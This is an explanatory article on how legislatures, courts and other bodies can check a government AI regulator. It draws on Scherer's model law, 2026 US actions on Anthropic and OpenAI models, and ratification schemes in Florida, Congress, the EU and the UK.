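# How to hold a government AI regulator to account: ratification, removal, judicial review, disclosure and liability

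## What an AI regulator does, how it can fail, and who can check it

An AI regulator is a public body with legal authority over the safety of AI systems. It may be a new agency or a new office inside an existing ministry. It may cover every AI product on the market or only frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. Medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants have had similar regulators for decades, but AI regulators are recent, and in the United States they are still mostly proposals.

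### Certifying, licensing and stopping

Certification is a finding that a system meets specified safety standards. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, by the lawyer Matthew Scherer (2016), proposes a voluntary version for the United States. A developer would test its system and submit the results, and government experts would then run their own tests and certify the system as safe if it passed. A developer who never applied could still sell its system, but would face harsher liability rules if the system hurt someone.

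Licensing goes further than voluntary certification because nobody may build or release a system without official permission. In the US, for example, a company cannot market a new drug to doctors until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, attributes much of the agency's strength to this power over market entry. If the regulator never decides on a licence application, the product stays off the market, whereas a company waiting for a voluntary certificate can still sell its product without the certificate's benefits.

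An emergency order suspends or restricts a model before the usual procedure is complete. A bipartisan House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Officials who use such a power will often have to act quickly on little evidence, and people may already depend on the model.

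The experts who assess a system can work for the government, as they do in Scherer's scheme, or outside it. In the EU, the maker of a pacemaker takes it to a notified body, typically a private firm that a national authority has authorised to assess medical devices. Some American legislators want a similar arrangement for AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, private "independent verification organisations" would assess models and officials would keep the power to issue emergency orders, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

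When private firms assess AI models, officials decide whether a firm is fit to judge models rather than whether a model is safe. A bad outcome may then come from a poor assessment or from a poor choice of assessor. Private firms can pay market salaries for scarce specialists. But where developers choose and pay their own assessor, as device makers do in the EU, a firm that refuses approval too often will lose customers.

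Public agencies also face this pull. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that fees from applicant companies pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates those fees with the industry every five years and reports to the companies on how it used the money and whether it met its deadlines.

### Two kinds of error, and abuse

A regulator can err by certifying a system it should have refused (a wrongful approval) or by refusing, delaying or stopping a system it should have allowed (a wrongful refusal). Given the same evidence, a stricter standard lets through fewer dangerous systems but holds back more harmless ones. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but gathering it takes time, and the delay harms the company waiting for an answer.

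Regulators often have poor evidence about AI. Scherer observes that when a technology is young, the researchers building it may be the only people able to judge its risks, and industry will outbid a government agency for them. Even if an agency hires well, its experts on current systems may struggle with the next generation. Staff numbers can also limit an agency. Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) that the EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 people when the bloc's enforcement powers were about to begin.

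A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) on Scherer's article makes the point more forcefully. If AI systems can act in ways that nobody planned, it is unclear how agency staff could certify one as safe. This is a good objection to any certificate that people read as a guarantee. It has less force against a narrow certificate, and Scherer's agency could certify a system only for certain settings or only in combination with certain safety procedures. That works for a self-driving car, but it is much harder for a general-purpose model because users keep finding new settings for it.

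The two errors also differ in who notices them. People injured after a wrongful approval can sue and talk to reporters, but after a wrongful refusal only the company has a grievance, because the public never learns what it missed. If a regulator holds back a model that would have found a flaw in hospital software before criminals did, the patients whose records are stolen have no reason to blame the regulator. Officials who fear blame will therefore lean towards refusal, unless the politicians they answer to push for approval. In the United States, political pressure has mostly been against restriction. The federal government, worried about overregulation, has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, as the Washington think tank CSIS recounts in *Toward a Federal Framework*.

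A regulator abuses its power when it uses it for some purpose other than safety. This is a separate problem from error, because an honest regulator can make either error and a corrupt one can reach the right answer by luck. A regulator might rush through the certificate of a company with friends in government. It might delay a critic's application for a year, or shut down the critic's model on a thin pretext. It might also expand its own remit, for example by redefining "AI" to include ordinary accounting software. Scherer notes that legislators fear this expansion, which he calls "mission creep", and respond by setting an agency's leadership structure and procedures in the law that creates it. Favouritism and revenge are harder to prevent by statute, because outsiders can't easily tell a delay out of spite from one out of caution.

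A check on one of these failures often makes another worse, so a legislature cannot simply add protections against all of them. For example, allowing the president to dismiss the regulator's leaders only for serious misconduct protects them when the White House wants a favour for a friendly company, but it also protects a careless leader. Scherer describes the wider drawback as alienation from the public and its elected representatives. Critics of the independent agencies of the 1930s called them "a headless 'fourth branch' of the Government".

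Fixing the agency's powers tightly in statute has a similar drawback. It limits mission creep, but it leaves the agency with outdated powers when the technology changes direction, which Scherer expects AI to do often. Deadlines stop officials from killing an application by ignoring it, but they also invite rushed certification, in which officials approve a system before completing the review that the evidence called for. If the agency must pay when a certified system fails, its staff have a reason to refuse anything doubtful. If a company can suspend a shutdown order merely by filing a lawsuit, it is protected from a vindictive regulator, but everyone else stays exposed to a model that may be dangerous. Any proposed check should therefore also be judged by which other failures it makes more likely.

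### How Scherer divides the work

Scherer called his model law the Artificial Intelligence Development Act. He wrote it more than six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and parts of it are dated. It is still useful because it assigns tasks to legislatures, agencies and courts according to what each does well and badly. It encourages developers to get certified by limiting their liability if they do, and it provides a public fund to compensate victims if the companies responsible are insolvent.

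**The legislature** sets the purposes. Scherer's statute would aim for AI that is safe, secure, open to human control and aligned with human interests. He gives this job to legislators because they have the best democratic claim to make value judgements, such as how much public risk is acceptable and whether soldiers or police should ever hand certain decisions to a machine.

Legislators are poorly placed to settle technical questions. Most are generalists who depend on lobbyists and brief committee hearings for information, and they have little time to learn more. Scherer notes that after the 2012 elections, the Democrats' congressional campaign committee advised new members to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls. So the legislature delegates the details to an agency and keeps some control over it through budgets, hearings and the power to withdraw the delegation.

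Scherer makes one exception to this delegation. The agency drafts the definition of AI and revises it periodically, since its experts are best placed to do so, but the legislature must ratify the definition. Scherer requires this because the definition determines how far the agency's jurisdiction reaches. Without ratification, the agency could expand its own jurisdiction by changing the definition.

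**The board** makes the rules. The executive appoints its members, who should have training or experience in AI, and the legislature approves them. The board decides how certification works, what testing developers may do beforehand, and what standards an applicant must meet on matters such as the risk of physical harm and the means of human control. It must publish draft rules several months before voting on them, take public comments and hold hearings.

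Scherer prefers an agency for this work because legislators can design one from scratch, staff it with specialists and shield it from electoral politics. An agency can also investigate on its own initiative, which a court rarely does, and it can act before anyone is harmed. He acknowledges that most of the flexibility disappears once the founding statute passes, and that federal rulemaking is so laborious that a rule may arrive after the products it covers have caused harm or gone out of date.

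**The expert staff** apply the rules to particular systems. An applicant must disclose its system's complete source code, the hardware and software used in testing, the test results, and anything else relevant to safety. The staff then run their own tests. New versions and new uses of certified systems would go through a quicker procedure. Separating the rule-makers from the certifiers also makes it harder for a board member to favor one company, though Scherer does not dwell on this. The member would have to work through a published rule that applies to all companies, or pressure staff whose job is to apply the existing one.

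**The courts** decide injury claims. Judges and juries are well suited to establishing the facts of a single case because the parties can force each other to hand over documents and courts have long experience dividing blame among several companies. In Scherer's scheme, a judge would also decide before trial whether the system that caused the harm was still the one the agency had certified, or whether somebody had modified it and when.

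Scherer would not let courts decide whether AI systems are safe in general. Courts see a technology only after it has hurt someone, and they hear far more about the feature that failed than about the people the technology helped. Drawing on the legal writer Peter Huber, he argues that judges and juries tend to overrate new dangers and underrate familiar ones. Lawyers pick cases for the likely payout and can nearly always find an expert to support their side. The bias matters because injury suits already punish wrongful approvals, while people who lost out through a wrongful refusal have no equivalent suit.

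Scherer's scheme has courts judge developers but sets out no procedure for judging the agency, which leaves a large gap for anyone designing a regulator now. His agency cannot ban an uncertified system, so he says little about how a company could fight a ban. He withheld that power because he thought it would stifle innovation, though he conceded that a regime as strict as drug approval might be necessary if AI "truly poses a catastrophic risk". Ordinary administrative law would fill part of the gap, since, as the IEET commentary points out, those whom an agency penalises can often appeal to a court. But a regulator that can refuse permission or shut down a running model needs far more checks than ordinary administrative law provides.

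### Checks before and after a decision

Scherer contrasts agencies, which can act before harm, with courts, which mostly act after it. For checks on the regulator itself, the relevant distinction is whether they come before or after the regulator's decision. A court that strikes down a certificate a week after officials issue it acts after the decision, but may still act before any harm.

Legislative approval of board members, ratification of the definition of AI and public comment on draft rules all come before the decision they are meant to control. They can stop a mistake before it does harm, but they cause delay, and the people doing the checking know less than they will later. Budget cuts, hearings, dismissal, court review and injury suits come after the decision, when there is a record to examine. They cannot undo an injury. Much of their value comes from making officials more careful,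 which happens only if an inquiry is likely to come while those officials are still in office.

Whether to check a regulator's decision before or after it is made should depend largely on how easily the decision can be reversed. A company that overturns a wrongful refusal has lost months of sales, which may ruin a small firm but does not endanger anyone. If a developer publishes a dangerous model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, no later ruling can retrieve the copies. That is a reason to put the heavier checks on approvals before the decision. Emergency orders should instead be checked soon after they are issued, because a long hearing beforehand would use up the time they are meant to save. Scherer proposed this approach for urgent changes to his testing requirements, which would take effect immediately, with public comment and a ratifying vote afterwards.

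### Where such regulators existed in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The EU does not require such models to win approval before release. China does require checks before release for many public services. Under its 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, services that could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities.

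The United States had no AI regulator with power to approve or stop models. A June executive order expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Ten days later, however, the government used export controls to cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

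Stronger powers had been proposed but not enacted. Besides the two House bills already mentioned, Senate negotiators were drafting a power to block unsafe releases, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Three House members had published an outline that included emergency authority to stop dangerous models, as described in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). California's governor had recommended a state shutdown power, and his elected successor had promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

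## Listing the powers to be checked, with the US review of AI models in 2026 as the example

Anyone designing checks on an AI regulator should begin by listing its powers, because each check applies to a particular kind of decision. For example, a right to appeal a refused certificate doesn't help a company when officials shut down a model it is already running. The list should include relevant powers that other departments hold, as well as informal requests if companies have reason to fear refusing them.

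For each power, the designer needs answers to six questions:

- Who decides? Courts and legislators need a named office to hold responsible.
- Under what legal authority? Without any, officials can only ask.
- By what standard? A developer should be able to predict, before paying for a training run, whether its model will face review.
- Within what time, and what happens if the time runs out?
- With what reasons, and who gets to read them?
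- Who can appeal, and to whom? A customer may lose as much from a shutdown as the developer does.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) proposed a similar test for the US government. Under this test, a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out what makes a model subject to review, how long review can last, who gets early access, how to contest a decision and what the public will learn. The power to grant early access should be listed separately, because officials who choose a model's first users give those users a commercial advantage, and a designer who thinks only about approvals and refusals will miss it.

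The United States in 2026 is a difficult example because Congress had not created an AI regulator, but within a few weeks that summer, officials caused one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to hold back a third model.

### Review before release under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The signed version allows up to 30 days and makes participation voluntary for developers.

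The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a classified process to measure how well models can carry out cyber operations. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share responsibility for it. The director of the NSA decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. A developer can ask in advance whether its model will qualify. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early.

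The 30 days end with the model's planned release to those partners. Many summaries wrongly describe them as the 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long a model may then stay with the partners, so a developer could cooperate fully and still wait much longer than a month to sell its product widely.

Two provisions limit the order's legal effect. Under the first, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under the second, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer who thinks the NSA director has misjudged its model cannot sue on the basis of the order. The order also leaves intact any powers departments already have under other laws, so the licensing provision does not stop the government from using those powers on new models.

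Capacity is also a concern. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that CISA has lost a third of its employees and almost all its top career staff under Trump, and that the Senate has confirmed nobody to lead it in that time.

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework that developers would use, and the White House announced on 3 August that they had met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The public could not read the finished framework. A White House official told Axios that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported the next day that only participating companies would receive the details. The companies at the White House meeting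 accepted the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings and spoke to reporters. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Officials from several agencies take part in each review, and they must keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who uses them. They have asked companies to submit versions close to the finished product.

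The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a strange gap in a pre-release review, because publishing weights is the one kind of release that officials cannot reverse.

More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In mid-October it was still secret, and Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

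### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos, which had fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied both in the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own employees.

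Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. It had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Commerce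 could therefore impose a licence requirement on its own, although the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, would help decide whether to grant the licence.

**The legal basis was doubtful.** Commerce relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick cited that risk in his letter, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.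 But the letter covered every foreign national, including people from allied countries who had no link to any military.

It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user receives answers to prompts, but never the model's weights or code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the export-control bureau issued opinions treating remote access to cloud software as outside its rules. Mayer Brown adds that a bill pending in Congress would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it had none.

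According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce would probably reply that access can give away the technology, because a rival could send a model vast numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay answers with an analogy from the existing rules. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States does not cover that version. The analogy is good, but the department could cite Anthropic's own warning that foreign laboratories copy its models by distillation.

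**The evidence was also in dispute.** Anthropic complained on the day of the order that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. The company argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases by frontier developers.

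It later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including much weaker ones, and all succeeded. If those tests are sound, the controls took two models off the market while the same ability remained on sale in others. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and Kessler described the government's own evaluation to the committee only in general terms. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Without the government's evidence, an outsider cannot tell whether this was a wrongful refusal.

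**The controls ended through negotiation.** On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, noting that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, citing his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Users regained access the next day.

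By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. The company had also offered government testers expanded early access to future models, staff to work beside them and a significant share of computing power. Some of these concessions may be good safety policy, but no published rule required them, and another developer in the same position would not know what officials expect it to offer.

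Members of Congress questioned the order in a letter dated 18 June, asking whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

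While Anthropic's models were offline, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a few government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch.

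OpenAI agreed, and opened a limited preview on 26 June. It planned to start with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", as Quartz (2026) reported. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company confirmed that it was acting at the government's request. It called the restriction a short-term step and objected to making it "the long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems. OpenAI assessed the model as below the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety policy. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

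The inventory's questions can barely be answered in this case. Officials cited security concerns but no statute or published standard. They set no public deadline, and OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal. It is also unclear who decided. The executive order has the NSA director decide which models are covered, in consultation with the National Cyber Director and the science adviser, but the request came from the White House. The framework that might have settled the procedure was still more than a month from completion.

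### The supply-chain-risk designation

The list should also include powers unrelated to the release of models, because officials can use them against the same companies. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation arose from a dispute over a contract to provide AI on classified systems, and OpenAI then signed its own contract to do so. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the designation as retaliation against a company that had insisted on limits to the use of its technology. In August the administration was still litigating the designation in federal court.

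Just Security noted that some observers suspected the government of singling Anthropic out when the export controls arrived four months after the designation. The Amazon report offers a more ordinary explanation, and Commerce lifted the controls in under three weeks. But Anthropic was already in court against one department and had reason to doubt the motives of another, and a private letter with few details could not settle those doubts. Publishing its reasons would have protected Commerce as well as Anthropic.

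### Licensing or voluntary cooperation

Critics argue that the government has created a licensing system without admitting it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who receives it first and when the public may use it. The centre is especially worried about the choice of trusted partners. It gives a hypothetical example in which an administration gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened.

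The administration calls the framework voluntary, and the text of the order supports that description. OpenAI also described its own limited release as voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's situation, according to Fortune (2026). The centre itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same.

Kessler's testimony, however, supports the critics. A congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that any company staying outside the order's process now knows that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict its models. OpenAI had received its request less than two weeks after Commerce used those tools on a competitor. No law forbids a company from refusing, but it would risk restrictions on its main product.

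There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers who knew the questions could train their models to pass. This justifies classifying the benchmarks, as the order does, but the case is weaker for keeping the rules on deadlines, eligibility and appeals secret. The administration's position on the framework has also shifted. In August an official defended withholding it even if it was unclassified, but in October the government responded to a lawsuit for the records by warning of "grave damage to national security", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). De Mooy points out that export rules for encryption and computer hardware have long used public thresholds, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

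For the most capable closed models, the critics describe the events of June and July more accurately than the administration does. A company had to wait for officials to agree before releasing a model, or risk losing its market. But an ordinary licensing law would usually give an applicant a deadline, a written decision and a route of appeal. A voluntary system need not provide any of these, because officials have not formally refused anything. Anthropic and OpenAI both pressed the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a codified process, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Anthropic went further and said that a statute should allow the government to block unsafe releases.

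The events of 2026 involved four powers over release, counting the choice of early users separately:

| Question | Review under the order | Export controls on Mythos and Fable | Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Choice of early users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | NSA director decides which models are covered; several agencies review them | Commerce Secretary | Two White House offices | Officials and developers together; for GPT-5.6, government approval of each customer |
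| Legal authority | Executive order; participation is voluntary | 2018 export-control act and a military-intelligence regulation, both a doubtful fit | None cited | Executive order; for Mythos, an exemption from the export controls |
| Standard | Classified threshold for cyber capability | Unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | General security concerns | No published criteria |
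| Time | Up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model | Immediate effect; withdrawn after 18 days | Cleared after 12 days; no public deadline | No limit in the order |
| Reasons | Assessments go to developers "as appropriate" | Letter named the risk without details; evidence was verbal at first | No detailed public reasons | None published |
| Appeal | The order creates no enforceable rights | Anthropic negotiated; a customer sued | No formal decision to appeal | No published route |
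| Checks missing | Public threshold, rule on extensions, enforceable appeal | Interagency review, public evidence, published conditions for lifting the order | Legal basis, deadline, written decision, appeal | Eligibility rules, public reasons, appeal for those left out |

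## Choosing which rules the legislature must approve

Congress never voted on the classified threshold that determines which models the US government reviews under Executive Order 14409. A legislature that wants a say in such decisions can require ratification, so that a regulator's rule takes effect, or stays in effect, only if legislators vote for it. It can also choose a weaker power, the right to object to a rule or repeal it.

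These arrangements differ most in what happens when the legislature does nothing, which is how it usually responds to a technical rule. If nobody schedules a bill, it fails without anyone having to vote against it.

### What silence does under each form

Under the strictest form of approval, the regulator submits a finished rule, which takes effect only if the legislature votes to approve it. Florida and Kansas require this for rules that cost more than about $1 million over five years, and Wisconsin for rules that cost $10 million or more over two years, according to Curtis (2025), in *Wisconsin's Administrative Revolution*. West Virginia has no cost threshold and treats every proposed legislative rule as a request for the legislature's permission to issue it.

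Under a power to object, a rule takes effect after a fixed period unless the legislature votes against it first. A rule with an expiry date takes effect at once and lapses on that date unless legislators renew it, so they can see what it did over a year or two before deciding whether to keep it. Under a power of override, a rule takes effect and stays in force until the legislature passes a law to cancel it, so a bad rule can last for decades if legislators do nothing.

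North Carolina and Florida show how much it matters whether a rule takes effect when legislators do nothing. In North Carolina, legislators must pass a bill to block a rule, and a 2010 study by the John Locke Foundation, a free-market group in the state, found that they had disapproved only about one rule in a thousand. Florida instead requires legislators to pass a bill before a costly rule can take effect. In 2021, the state's agriculture commissioner proposed banning polystyrene packaging in grocery stores, but the ban failed because no bill to approve it advanced, according to Ballotpedia's *Florida REINS-style state law*.

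The default also affects how hard it is for lobbyists to block a rule. In North Carolina, a company has to win majorities in two chambers. In Florida, it only has to persuade a few leaders to leave the bill off the calendar, and the public will find it hard to tell which leaders were responsible.

Many states mix these forms. *Unpacking State Legislative Vetoes* (Clinger and Seifter, 2023) lists vetoes by two houses, vetoes by a single committee, temporary suspensions, ratification and sunset laws. A power's label can mislead, as in the paper's example of a Wisconsin committee that blocked rules for years by repeating "temporary" suspensions.

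Iowa has a milder version that deserves more attention. A joint committee there can delay a rule for 70 days or until the end of the next legislative session. If the committee formally objects to a rule, the agency must prove in any later lawsuit that the rule is valid, and must pay the challenger's costs if the challenger wins (Anderson and Poynor, *A Constitutional and Empirical Analysis of Iowa's Administrative Rules Review Committee Procedure*, 2015). Legislators who doubt a rule but cannot judge its technical merits can thus make the agency defend it in court if someone sues.

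### The limits on Congress

*INS v. Chadha*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision, prevents Congress from copying most of these state models. An immigration statute allowed either chamber to cancel a decision by the Attorney General to let a deportable person stay in the country. Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, won such a decision, and the House of Representatives cancelled it by resolution in December 1975. The Court held that an act changing the legal rights of people outside Congress is legislation, so both chambers must pass it and the president must have the chance to sign or veto it. A veto by one chamber or a committee skips these steps and is therefore invalid. Iowa's shift in the burden of proof would probably be invalid too if a congressional committee tried it.

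Under *Chadha*, Congress can delay a rule while members consider it, or provide that the rule has no force until both chambers and the president approve it by law. To block a delayed rule, Congress must pass a law. If the president vetoes that law, overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and the president will often have appointed the officials who wrote the rule.

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a federal agency must submit each new rule to Congress, and members have 60 legislative days to introduce a resolution of disapproval. Senators cannot filibuster the resolution, so it needs only a simple majority in the Senate (The Regulatory Review, *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*, 2026). If the president signs it, the rule is void and the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless Congress specifically authorises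 it.

By 11 December 2025, presidents had signed 42 such resolutions, 22 of them in 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions...* (2025). Trump signed 38 of the 42. Presidents had vetoed another 17, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. Congress has mostly used the act when a new president wants to undo the last one's late decisions, because presidents rarely overturn their own administration's rules, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

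This makes the act a poor check on an AI regulator that is doing what the current president wants. The act can also do lasting damage to a good regulator. If Congress cancelled a rule with a badly drafted compute threshold, the ban on similar rules could stop the agency from issuing a better one, and lawyers would dispute how different the new rule had to be.

The REINS Act (Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny) would reverse the default for major rules, chiefly those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, so that none could take effect until Congress approved it. An earlier version gave Congress 70 session days to approve a rule before it failed, and let the president put a rule into force for 90 days in an emergency, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny (REINS) Act*. Because Congress would have to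 pass a law to approve a rule, the bill complies with *Chadha*.

The House passed versions of the REINS Act in 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2023, but the Senate never did. In 2025 supporters tried to attach it to the annual budget package, but the Senate parliamentarian struck out key parts for breaking budget rules, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Who Signs Off on Major Rules*. E&E News' *GOP renews deregulation push despite megalaw loss* reported that the House then put a version into its spending legislation for fiscal 2026. It had still not become law in May 2026, when opponents urged congressional leaders, in the National Consumer Law Center's *Letter Opposing REINS in Reconciliation* (2026), to keep it out of another budget bill.

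### Objection in the EU, approval in the UK

The EU's AI Act gives legislators the power to object. Article 97 sets out how the European Commission may adopt delegated acts, which are rules that amend or supplement parts of the law. The Commission first consults experts from the member states, then adopts the delegated act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. Either institution has three months to object and can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the delegated act enters into force.

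Either the Parliament or the Council can block the act alone, a kind of veto that *Chadha* forbids in the United States. But objecting is hard because the Council needs a qualified majority and the Parliament needs a majority of all its members, so an absent member of the Parliament in effect supports the Commission. Article 97 also limits the delegation, which runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Either can revoke it at any time.

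The EU AI Act lets the Commission use delegated acts to change the list of high-risk uses and the amount of training compute, currently 10^25 operations, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Changing the definition of an AI system requires an amendment to the act, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature.

In the UK, ministers make most detailed rules as statutory instruments. Under the affirmative procedure, a minister lays a draft before Parliament, and it becomes law only if both Houses approve it. Members can almost never amend the draft. Under a variant for urgent matters, the instrument takes effect immediately but lapses unless both Houses approve it within a set period, often 28 or 40 days.

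The affirmative procedure is formally as strict as Florida's, but the government controls the Commons timetable and usually has a majority, so it can schedule the vote and expect to win. The Commons last rejected a statutory instrument of any kind in 1979. The procedure still forces ministers to explain themselves in public, and the prospect of embarrassment may lead them to withdraw a weak draft. But an approval vote is not a reliable way to stop a regulator's rule where the same party runs the regulator and the legislature.

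### Fifteen years of ratification in Florida

Florida's legislature passed its ratification law unanimously in 2010. Governor Charlie Crist vetoed it, predicting that "nearly every rule would have to await an act of the Legislature", according to Holland & Knight's *The 2010 Amendments to the APA* (2011). Legislators overrode the veto that November.

According to the Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2025), a state agency must now estimate a rule's effects over its first five years. If the rule is likely to add more than $1 million in regulatory costs, or to do that much harm to growth or business competitiveness, it cannot take effect until the legislature ratifies it.

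Crist's prediction was wrong. In the first four years, agencies filed 8,535 rules and sent the legislature 36 valid requests for ratification, or about one for every 240 rules. The law's effect on the other rules is hard to measure. Agencies proposed an average of 2,553 rules a year from 1999 to 2010 and 2,106 from 2011 to 2018, according to the Foundation for Government Accountability (2023), which campaigns for less regulation. The count then fell to 1,074 in 2023 and rose to 1,451 in 2025, according to the Joint Administrative Procedures Committee's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

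Some of that fall was due to Florida's governors. Radey's *Legislature Considers Rulemaking Revisions* (2011) reported that Governor Rick Scott suspended rulemaking at the agencies under his control within weeks of taking office in 2011, so the suspension and the new law came at almost the same time. Even the Platte Institute's *Research Note*, which urges Nebraska to copy the law, credits Florida's governors with cutting the number of new rules.

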